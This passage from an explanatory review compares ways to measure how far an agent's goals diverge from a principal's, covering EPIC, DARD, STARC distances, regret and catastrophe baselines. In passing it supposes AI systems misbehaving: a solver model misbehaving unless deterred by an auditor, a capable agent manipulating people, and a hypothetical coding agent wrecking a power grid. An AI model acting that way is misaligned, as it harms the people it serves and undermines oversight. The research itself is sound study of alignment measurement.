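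The results come from small simulated tasks where the experimenters knew the true reward, which evaluators rarely know outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one good proxy from a large set of human data and measuring other reward functions against it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a reward function within 0.10 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward. They also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and putting more trust in large clusters of similar ones. Clusters are weaker evidence, because models trained on the same mistaken judgements could be similar and all wrong.

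### DARD: using steps that can happen

EPIC's averages include steps between every pair of states, even if no action leads from one to the other. This works when the reward function is a formula someone wrote down. A learned reward function, however, was not trained on impossible steps and may give them arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room as an impossible step.

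Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to pick the steps:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The potentials still cancel, and the method again ends by taking the Pearson distance. Some steps from S′ to S″ may be impossible, but they connect nearby states, so they resemble real steps more closely than most of those in EPIC's averages.

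Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in a game where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. With coverage from random actions, a reward function learned from reward labels was at a distance of 0.690 from the true reward under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. DARD was the better indicator of performance, because a policy trained on the learned function earned 12.0, compared with 9.6 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. When they trained the same kind of reward model on impossible steps as well, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which suggests that those steps had caused the large EPIC distance.

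In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, EPIC put two learned reward functions in the wrong order:

| Reward function for the robot arm | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD's order is correct, but a reader could hardly tell from distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that one policy would earn less than half as much as the other. The distances changed little when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model of the arm's movements.

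DARD is less suitable for tasks in which neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, as when a robot makes many tiny movements towards a goal, because noise in the reward model can outweigh the real differences. DARD also assumes that the environment will work in much the same way after deployment. It therefore offers less protection than EPIC against a change that makes new steps possible, which weakens part of the original case for direct comparison.

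Both distances also need a lot of data. On a grid of 100 cells, there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one cell to another, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested EPIC with rewards for many steps missing, using eight states and reward functions that differed only by shaping. The canonical reward for a given step should have been the same for all of them. With complete data it was, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms to the formula so that it relies mostly on steps likely to be in the data. The distances of Skalse and colleagues track worst-case regret slightly better than EPIC and DARD, but Nyanhongo and colleagues found that they take much more computation.

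### Conflicting goals in a population

Researchers can also compare goals directly when there are more than two parties. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment in a group of people and AI systems as the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. The paper calculates this separately for each "problem area", because two parties can agree in one area but not another. Each pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 to 1, which the measure multiplies by the geometric mean of how much the two parties care about the area.

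One of their examples has a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system, with weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. For groceries, every pair of goals has a conflict value of 0.1, and the average over the three pairs after weighting is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the recommender wants to maximise the bill. Their goals have a conflict value of 0.9, and the weighted average over the three pairs is 0.42. The overall score is the mean of the two averages, 0.26.

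The scores need careful interpretation. In a large population divided equally between two incompatible goals, the score approaches 0.5, because half of all random pairs agree. With four such goals, it approaches 0.75. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not address whether an agent's actions turn out well for it or account for differences in power. For example, the shop's recommender would contribute just as much to the score if the customer never opened the app.

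### Agent X's total loss

Agent X scores 0.83 for individual alignment, yet the principal loses everything when X chooses. The Mirage reward function in the maze experiment has the same flaw. Gleave and colleagues made it identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way place, where it gives more reward than the goal does. When measured with coverage from random actions, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the learned functions, but policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned function.

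A supporter of direct comparison can reply that the distance describes the parties' goals and isn't meant to predict a particular choice. X causes a total loss because all 101 outcomes are available. Suppose instead that the agent chooses from a random menu of n outcomes, and that regret is measured against the best outcome on the menu. X then causes a loss only if outcome 0 is on the menu, and the principal's average regret is (n − 1)/100. Y causes a loss unless outcome 100 is on the menu, and the average regret is (101 − n)/(n + 1) times that with X. With two options, the averages are 0.01 for X and 0.33 for Y. X is the better agent for menus of fewer than 50 outcomes, and Y for menus of more than 50. An evaluator who doesn't know what options the agent will have may therefore be right to prefer X.

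The evaluator can also choose weights to suit the use. Sourbut and colleagues mention giving more weight to important or plausible outcomes, and Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. Mirage's distance rose from 0.017 to 0.397 when coverage came from a mixture of random and expert actions, which reached more of the maze. In the 101-outcome example, a principal who fears disaster could put half the weight on its worst outcome, outcome 0, without working out what any agent would choose. X's individual alignment would then fall from 0.83 to 0.22, below the score for unrelated preferences.

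The same weights would lower Y's score to 0.006, even though Y picks the principal's favourite outcome. The evaluator could rank Y above X by splitting extra weight equally between outcomes 0 and 100, but those two outcomes would need about 97% of the total weight. The only obvious reason to choose such weights is that X would pick outcome 0 and Y would pick outcome 100.

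## The case for measuring what the chosen policy costs the principal

An evaluator who weights outcomes by what X and Y would pick has already predicted what each agent will do. Supporters of regret as a measure skip the weights and calculate how much the principal would lose from the predicted choice. They argue that an agent's preferences affect the principal, or anyone else, only if the agent acts on them.

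*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this view to AI training, using one model that solves problems and another that audits the solver. The principal wants the solver to behave well and, because audits are expensive, would rather not have a well-behaved solver audited. A designer picks rewards for both models, the models adapt to them, and the principal's utility depends only on how the models then behave. The best rewards are those that produce the behaviour the principal values most, and they need not resemble the principal's own utility function. An auditor rewarded for each fault it finds benefits from faults the principal doesn't want, but the threat of an audit may still deter the solver from misbehaving.

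A second argument is that some differences in reward never change a choice and so do no harm. Suppose an agent has the same rewards as the can-collecting robot's owner, except that a rescue counts as c instead of −3. On a low battery, the agent values recharging at 12.41, and searching once before returning to the owner's best policy at 12.79 + c/2, so it recharges when c is below about −0.76. An agent with c = −1 acts exactly as the owner would like, even though its penalty for a rescue is only a third of the owner's. An agent with c = −0.7 searches all the time, which lowers the owner's expected return by about 5 when the battery starts high. The two agents' rewards for a rescue differ from the owner's by 2.0 and 2.3, so a utility gap would hardly separate them.

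The measure also requires no utility function for the agent, as long as the evaluator knows the agent's policy. This is a considerable advantage when the agent is a neural network, because researchers cannot reliably identify a network's goals.

### Matching an expert without learning its goals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can learn to perform nearly as well as an expert without finding out the expert's reward function. Their main example is driving, where people trade off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else. Few drivers could write down the exact weights, but most can demonstrate the trade-offs by driving.

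Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The weights w are unknown. The value of a policy is then

J(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the values differ by at most ε for any weights whose own Euclidean norm is at most 1. A learner can therefore guarantee a good result by matching the expert's feature totals.

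The algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a policy that is best for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies then has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features the algorithm needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. Each round's weights are a guess at the expert's reward function, but the guarantee holds even if every guess is wrong.

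In a grid of 128 by 128 cells with rewards in a few regions, Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and favours the right lane, the researcher spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle lane and 13% in the left lane. The learned policy spent 60%, 23% and 9%. Of the six features they reported, the left lane had the largest difference, 0.042. They assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so if only these six features matter, the two policies' average rewards per step differ by at most 0.042.

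The guarantee is relative to the expert, so the learner's regret can be as large as the expert's regret plus ε. One of the other styles was to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy hit cars slightly more often than the demonstrator did. If the features omit something that affects the expert's reward, the learner can also fall short by an amount proportional to the largest reward they leave out.

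### A limit on the loss in every state

Daniel Brown and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2021. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V*(s) is the best value the principal could get from state s onwards and V^π(s) is the value it gets from π. Regret usually covers only the state in which the task begins. The agent that searches all the time loses its owner 5.0 if it starts with a high battery and 6.2 if it starts with a low one, so it is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 6.2. A policy that does well from the usual starting point but badly after an accident would also fail, even if the accident never happened during testing.

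Verifying this by calculating both values for every state is impractical in large tasks. If the agent always picks the best policy by its own reward function, and that function is a weighted sum of the same features as the principal's, the evaluator can instead work out in advance which weights lead to acceptable choices. Each condition is an inequality, such as c < −0.76 for the robot, and the evaluator only has to ask for the agent's weights and check them. For the robot, one question about rescues is enough. The answer is evidence of how the agent will behave, so an agent with c = −1 passes with ε = 0 even though its rewards differ from the principal's.

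Brown and colleagues analysed exact alignment tests for rational agents, and approximate and heuristic tests for harder cases, such as when the human has values but no explicit reward function. They tried them in a range of grid worlds and a simulated driving task. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many environments.

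### A formula for games

In a game, the principal's payoff depends on its own move as well as the agent's. Alex Turner, who developed a metric with Jacob Stavrianos that changes with the unit of payoff, asked in an online discussion how to measure one player's alignment with another. Several participants suggested the correlation between their payoffs. Turner objected that correlation is the same in both directions, counts outcomes that neither player would choose, and ignores what the players do.

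Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a formula that Turner accepted as a solution. If the principal plays strategy α and the agent plays β, the agent's alignment with the principal is

[J_H(α, β) − min J_H(α, β′)] / [max J_H(α, β′) − min J_H(α, β′)]

where β′ ranges over everything the agent could have played and α stays fixed. The score is 0 if the agent did the worst it could for the principal and 1 if it did the best. It equals 1 minus normalised regret when the agent's strategies are the only ones that vary. Changing the unit or zero point of the principal's payoffs has no effect, and the agent's payoffs don't appear at all.

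The prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs below list the principal's first.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Principal cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Principal defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the principal cooperates, it gets 3 when the agent cooperates and 0 when the agent defects. An agent that cooperates scores (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1, and one that defects scores 0. If the principal defects, its payoffs are 5 and 1, and the scores are again 1 and 0. An agent that defects with probability q scores 1 − q whatever the principal does. The agent always gets a higher payoff by defecting, so a self-interested agent scores 0, while one that cooperates anyway scores 1. The correlation between the two players' payoffs is about −0.69 for both agents.

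In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that deliberately loses scores 1. Turner thought this was conceptually right. If the principal plays heads or tails with equal probability, the formula gives 0/0, because the agent's move then doesn't affect the principal's expected payoff. Turner suggested a score of 1 in such cases, since the agent can do no harm. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, because one could equally well call such an agent perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed. Kosoy also suggested letting the agent move after seeing the principal's strategy, which avoids the problem when one wants to assume that the agent plays its best reply.

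### Preferences that an agent doesn't act on

If an agent deliberately loses at matching pennies, it is not obvious what its payoff of +1 for winning means. Turner and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about this in the same discussion. Turner treated payoffs as a description of how good each outcome is for a player, without assuming that the player tries to get the best one. Shah asked where the numbers would then come from, and how they can be preferences if the agent is free not to follow them.

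Turner replied that someone can have preferences without knowing how to satisfy them, or while sometimes acting irrationally. Turner's example was a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. Shah accepted that agents make mistakes, but thought that "wants" loses its meaning if an agent does the exact opposite of what it supposedly wants. Shah was also drawn to a more radical view, that an abstract agent has only revealed preferences, which are those we can infer from its choices. People are different because they can also state their preferences.

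Someone who measures the principal's loss doesn't need to settle this dispute. An agent that deliberately loses gives the principal the same payoff on either view, and Shah considered the absence of the agent's utility function to be the main strength of Kosoy's formula. The dispute matters a lot to someone who compares utility functions. If Shah's radical view is right, the agent's utility function is a summary of its choices, and comparing it with the principal's is an indirect way to compare behaviour. If Turner is right, the utility function is a further fact about the agent that somebody has to discover, and that choices alone may not reveal. But on Turner's view, an agent could also cause little loss because it is bad at pursuing harmful goals.

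### What to measure a loss against

Kosoy's formula and normalised regret can mislead because both depend on the worst possible outcome. For example, the prisoner's dilemma could have a third move, sabotage, that gives the principal −100 and gives the agent a payoff so low that it would never choose it. If the principal cooperates and the agent defects, the agent then scores (0 + 100)/(3 + 100), or about 0.97. Without the sabotage option, the same choice with the same result scores 0.

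The best attainable value can be an equally awkward baseline for regret. *Best-of-Tails* studies methods that draw a limited number of responses from an existing language model and favour the ones a reward model scores highly. It measures regret against the best possible response, even if the model would never produce it. Suppose the best possible response is worth 1.0, the best one the model can produce is worth 0.8, and the method achieves 0.7 on average. Regret is then 0.3, but no way of choosing among the model's responses could have brought it below 0.2.

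For a principal deciding whether to delegate at all, it is more natural to compare the agent's choice with what the principal would get by choosing for itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* points out that people hand their investments to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' competence is worth more to them than the fees. An agent can also reach options that the principal can't. If the principal can find only two random outcomes of the 101 and picks the better, it gets 0.67 on average. With access to all 101, Agent Y gets it 1.00, although Y and the principal disagree about nearly everything else, while Agent X gets it 0.

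The robot that searches all the time has a normalised regret of 1, the worst possible, but it still earns its owner 8.75. If the owner would otherwise have no robot and nobody else would collect the cans, the alternative is worth 0 and the robot is a clear improvement. The assessment of the policy therefore depends on the reference value used.

The reference value matters when someone has to decide whether an agent is good enough to use, or compares losses across tasks. Neither the reference value nor the scaling affects the choice between two agents in the same task, because subtracting the same number from both values, or dividing both by the same range, leaves the better agent ahead.

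### A definition of catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that neither the best nor the worst attainable value is suitable for studying catastrophic risk. A result below the best may still improve on the present. The worst is what a skilled and malicious agent would bring about, whereas most alignment researchers worry about an agent that causes harm while pursuing something else. They compare such an agent to people who cut down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture would be.

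Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference values. The baseline value, V^∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Anything lower is detrimental, but that can include a robot that knocks over a vase, so they need a second point to give the scale a unit. The orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the principal's preferences. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the principal's reward function and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

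V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅

An η of 0 means that performance is no better than it would be without the agent, and an η of 1 means that the agent has undone all the benefits of the present state and of what people would have done with it.

In their worked example, the world is a 48-by-48 grid, with high rewards near one cell and equally large penalties near another. Past human activity has brought the world close to the good cell, and people would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a cell picked without regard to anyone's preferences is as likely to be near the bad cell as the good one. A policy worth 3.9 would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic.

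Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value should be called "catastrophic". Players build cities out of blocks. If every block were random, the result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, so the players' work would be gone. The result would be just as unlikely to contain the city they would hate most. A program describing a desirable city would have to be much longer than one that picks blocks at random.

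*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) used the expected result of a highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary reward function as the lower reference value. The group later gave up a definition of this kind because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a given environment, which isn't obvious. The value of random actions, a common zero point in tests of game-playing systems, has a related problem. Random actions achieve little in most environments, but in some they could do enormous damage.

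One of the earlier paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as good as it is under human management. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this outcome is worth 90 to the operator, the best attainable value is 100, the worst is −900, and the orthogonal value is 0. The table compares three possible results of deploying the agent.

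| Value to the operator | Normalised regret | Change from baseline | Largest η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.005 | +5 | not detrimental |
| 60 | 0.04 | −30 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −90 | 1 |

Under normalised regret, losing everything of value in the grid is a loss of only 10%, because most of the range covers outcomes that only a malicious agent would seek. Marklund and colleagues' definition separates the three results much better.

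This measure makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases but cannot guarantee. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, although they argue that the result in Minecraft would be similar for any commonly used language. Outside toy examples, nobody can calculate the orthogonal value exactly. A low baseline also makes a mediocre agent look good, so an operator who wants to know how much better the agent could be still needs to measure regret.

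### Good results by luck or narrow agreement

Agent Y would get a perfect result on the 101 outcomes under all of these reference values, since it picks the principal's favourite. A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's formula raised the general problem that the formula scores only what an agent does in one situation, while people who call an agent aligned usually mean that it would act in their interests in a wide range of situations. One could treat everything the agent will ever do as a single game, but the participant thought that a high score would then mean only that the agent's behaviour as a whole turns out well.

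Supporters of regret can accept that description, because good results overall are what they want to measure. They respond to Agent Y by calculating the loss over many decision problems instead of one, and an evaluator who knows roughly how often each problem will come up can take the average. Suppose an agent sometimes faces all 101 outcomes and otherwise faces two random ones. The principal's loss from X is 1 in the first case and averages 0.01 in the second, while the loss from Y is 0 in the first and averages 0.33 in the second. X is the better agent if the full menu comes up in fewer than about 24% of decisions, and Y is better if it comes up more often. The average reflects Y's disagreement with the principal to the extent that the disagreement leads to losses for the principal.

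The evaluator has to estimate correctly how often each decision problem arises, and the agent can affect those frequencies. As *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* notes, a more capable agent encounters different problems than the principal would have, and has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation techniques. An average over the principal's usual decisions could therefore leave out the ones that matter most.

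A more cautious evaluator can use the maximum loss over all the problems that might come up. X causes the principal a loss of 1.00 on the menu of outcomes 0 and 100, and Y causes a loss of 0.99 on the menu of outcomes 0 and 99. Both agents fail, and so would almost any other, because a menu containing only a and b produces a loss whenever the agent prefers b and the principal prefers a. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves a more general result that also allows for differences in belief. If the set of possible problems is rich enough, a principal should be willing to delegate all of them only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that the principal has after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities. An evaluator who starts with the loss from a single choice but wants a guarantee for every possible menu therefore ends up comparing complete rankings.

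## The case for comparing how each party ranks all policies

An agent may share the principal's favourite policy and still do serious damage if it follows a policy it values slightly less. For example, the owner of the can-collecting robot and the agent that counts a rescue as −1 instead of −3 share a best policy, worth 13.8 to both, so regret is zero. But the agent values constant searching at 13.25, only 4% less, while the owner values it at 8.75, lower than any other policy. If training stops a little early, the robot may search constantly.

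Skalse and colleagues guard against this by considering every change of policy that the agent would accept, not only a change to its favourite:

worst-case regret = max [J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂)] / [max J_H(π) − min J_H(π)]

The maximum at the front covers all pairs of policies with J_A(π₂) ≥ J_A(π₁), so moving from π₁ to π₂ is never a loss by the agent's standard. Normalised regret is the special case in which π₁ is π_H and π₂ is π_A. For the robot, let π₁ be a policy that recharges on a low battery but sometimes waits on a high one, just often enough that the policy is worth 13.25 to both parties. The agent would accept constant searching instead, which is worth 4.5 less to the owner. Dividing by the range of 5.04 gives a worst-case regret of 0.89.

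Worst-case regret is zero only when both parties rank all policies in the same order, unless the principal is indifferent among all policies. Calculating it directly means searching over pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues instead constructed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, a family of distances between reward functions that stay within constant factors of worst-case regret.

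### Building a STARC metric

The calculation first canonicalises each reward function. EPIC's canonicalisation removes only potential shaping, but a STARC metric's also removes S′-redistribution, so two reward functions get the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by these two transformations. Each canonical form is then divided by its norm to remove differences of scale. If all policies have equal value under a reward function, its canonical form is zero and stays at zero. The last step is to measure the distance between the two standardised functions, using any norm or some other measures, such as the angle between them.

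Skalse and colleagues give a simple formula for the canonical form, which they call value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The average is over the states S′ that action a can lead to, which removes the effect of redistribution. V^π(s) is the value of following some fixed policy π from state s. It acts as a potential and cancels any shaping. Any π works, as long as it is the same for both reward functions.

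For the can-collecting robot, let π be the policy of waiting forever. With the original rewards, waiting forever is worth 10 from either state, so the canonical reward for searching on a high battery is 2 − 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. With the shaped rewards from the earlier example, waiting forever is worth 10 from a high battery and 20 from a low one. A search on a high battery is equally likely to leave the battery high or low, so the next state is worth 15 on average and the canonical reward is again −2.5 − 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 1.

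| Battery and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 2 | −2.5 | 1 |
| High, wait | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low, search | −0.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Low, wait | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Low, recharge | 0 | 10 | −1 |

Each canonical reward is what the robot would gain by taking the action once and then waiting forever, compared with waiting from the start.

An agent that counts a rescue as −1 has the same canonical rewards, except that searching on a low battery scores −0.5. Using the Euclidean norm, with distances halved to run from 0 to 1, this agent is 0.24 from the owner, and an agent that counts a rescue as −0.7 is 0.28 from the owner. Regret separates these two agents completely, but their worst-case regrets are 0.89 and 1, so a measure of the whole ranking can reasonably put them close together.

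Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version of the distance whose canonical form is the equivalent reward function with the smallest Euclidean norm. They also halve the distance, so that 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. They say that unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives √2/2, or about 0.71. It gives 0.5 between an ordinary reward function and one that ranks all policies equally.

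### Reward functions as directions

These distances track worst-case regret for a geometric reason. Any policy can be described by a list of the expected discounted number of times it takes each possible step. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that step. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, the points for all achievable policies fill a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners.

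A reward function is then a direction across the solid. Value rises in that direction, and the corner furthest along it is a best policy. Canonicalisation removes any part of the direction that points out of the space containing the solid, because no change of policy moves that way and so that part doesn't affect how policies compare. This usually removes most of the reward function. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 4,096 separate rewards, but the canonical forms have only 96 dimensions.

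The principal and the agent rank all policies the same way if their directions are the same, and in reverse order if their directions are opposite. Otherwise, a move across the solid at right angles to the agent's direction makes no difference to the agent but can reduce the principal's utility. The reduction is proportional to the length of the move and the sine of the angle between the two directions, so when the angle is small, even the longest such move reduces the principal's utility only slightly. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric equals this angle up to constant factors.

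### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of reward functions,

worst-case regret ≤ U × d

and complete if there is a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L × d

If a distance is sound, a small enough distance guarantees small worst-case regret, so it gives no false reassurance. Completeness guarantees the converse, that small worst-case regret implies a small distance, which rules out false alarms. It also requires a distance of zero between two reward functions that each rank all policies equally. The constants can depend on the environment but not on the reward functions.

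All STARC metrics have both properties. The proof of soundness starts from two standardised reward functions that differ by at most δ at every step, so the values they give any policy differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). If the agent accepts a switch, the principal loses at most twice that amount on the standardised scale, because the values can differ by that much for each of the two policies. On the principal's own scale, the loss is multiplied by the norm of the principal's canonical rewards, which is at most a constant times the range between the principal's best and worst attainable values.

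To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the solid of achievable policies contains a small ball. They pick two policies on opposite sides of the ball that the agent values equally. The principal's loss from switching between them grows with the angle between the two directions, and the angle is at least a constant times the STARC distance.

Any two distances with both properties must agree up to constants. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then

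L₁ × d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ × d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping their roles gives a limit in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics in any substantial way. That is true of the form of the guarantee, but it leaves the constants open, and they can be large enough to decide whether a measured distance is of any use.

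### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Skalse and colleagues show that it is not complete with two reward functions that reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the action leaves the agent where it is and a small positive amount if it moves the agent to a second state. The other swaps these rewards. If there are only these two states, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action there, whatever the transition probabilities. Yet the EPIC distance between them is greater than zero. Skalse and Abate add that redistribution alone can produce two equivalent reward functions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

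The proof that EPIC is not sound starts with an agent whose rewards are the negative of the robot owner's, so the agent's best policy is the owner's worst and regret is 1. Suppose we then add 1,000 to both parties' reward for completing a search on a low battery and subtract 1,000 from both parties' reward for a rescue. The two outcomes are equally likely, so no policy's value changes for either party and regret is still 1. But these changes are much larger than everything else in the two reward functions, so the EPIC distance falls almost to zero.

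This is consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which multiplies the EPIC distance by the size of the principal's rewards. The additions make those rewards hundreds of times larger without changing what any policy is worth, so the bound remains true but is too loose to be useful. Skalse and colleagues instead compare a loss with the principal's range, as normalised regret does. But EPIC's designers wanted a distance that does not depend on the environment, and the additions can matter in a different one. If the chance of a rescue fell to 40%, the additions would be worth 200 per search to both parties, who would then agree about almost everything.

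One criticism of DARD is that its canonical form may rank policies differently from the original reward function. This is because one of DARD's terms depends jointly on the states before and after a step, in a way that potential shaping cannot. Canonicalising twice can also give a different answer from canonicalising once, and nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD.

DARD is also not always complete, because impossible steps can still affect it. In the counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions both give zero reward for every possible step, so every policy has a value of zero under both. For impossible steps, one function rewards the first of two actions and the other rewards the second. The DARD distance between them is positive, although both rank all policies equally.

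### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Most randomly generated reward functions are nearly unrelated, so they also blended each pair in 16 steps to obtain similar ones, giving 49,152 comparisons in total. For each comparison, they averaged the normalised regret each party would have from following the other's best policy. The experiment therefore tests how well the distances predict losses from chosen policies, whereas the theorems are about worst-case regret.

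The table shows the correlation with regret for several ways of preparing the rewards. One column uses the Euclidean norm for both scaling and distance, as in the original EPIC and DARD, and the other uses the best combination of norms for each method.

| Preparation of the rewards | Euclidean norm | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
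| Value adjustment without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC had a clear lead with the Euclidean norm. Much of that lead disappeared with better norms, and the highest score went to a measure that isn't strictly a STARC metric. Most of the best combinations for the other methods weight each step by its probability, which excludes impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. STARC's advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of norm. Its correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 once the rewards were scaled, while EPIC's fell as low as 0.052.

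Computing a STARC metric requires the value of the fixed policy π under each reward function. Skalse and colleagues consider this easy to compute because it doesn't require finding the best policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating a policy's value requires repeated passes over the states and can take about as much computation as finding the best policy.

A second test used Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples. The scale here runs from 0 to 2.

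| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the distance in the top row should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate adds up absolute errors, so noise in either direction increases it. They do not regard this as a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to use the regret guarantee, which requires the actual distance. An evaluator who measured 0.9 for a single learned reward function could not tell whether the function was perfect or badly wrong.

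### Agents X and Y

Subtracting the mean from each party's utilities gives a suitable canonical form on the 101 outcomes. Half the Euclidean STARC distance then equals the Pearson distance. For Agent X, this distance is √(3/102), or about 0.17, which corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees. X picks the principal's worst outcome, so worst-case regret is 1 and the constant U must be at least 1/0.17, or about 5.8.

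The constant U has to grow with the number of outcomes. If the outcomes run from 0 to n and X differs from the principal in the same way, the distance is √(3/(n + 2)) and worst-case regret is still 1. With n = 10,000, U must be at least 58. For a one-off choice among N outcomes, U = √(2N) is always enough, and for N = 101 that is about 14. With that constant, only a distance below 0.07 rules out a total loss, so the principal had no protection against X, whose distance was 0.17.

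Another STARC metric gives X a very different score. Instead of using the Euclidean norm, it divides each party's utilities by the range between that party's best and worst values, then takes the largest difference between the parties at any single outcome.

| Agent | Regret | Worst-case regret | Distance, Euclidean | Distance, range and largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
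| Y | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.985 | 0.99 |
| Exact opposite of the principal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measure in the last column puts X as far from the principal as an agent with exactly opposite preferences. For one-off choices, U = 2 is now enough however many outcomes there are. But relying on the largest difference lets a single unimportant outcome determine the score. In the random environments, a STARC metric that used the largest value for both scaling and distance correlated with regret at only 0.756. An average would better predict typical losses, but an evaluator who most fears a catastrophe might still prefer the largest difference.

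Agent Y picks the principal's favourite outcome but does badly on every measure of the whole ranking, mainly because it prefers outcome 0 to outcome 99. The worst switch starts from a lottery, since policies can include lotteries. A lottery with a 99% chance of outcome 100 and a 1% chance of outcome 99 is worth 0.9999 to the principal but only 0.99 to Y. Y would accept outcome 0 in its place.

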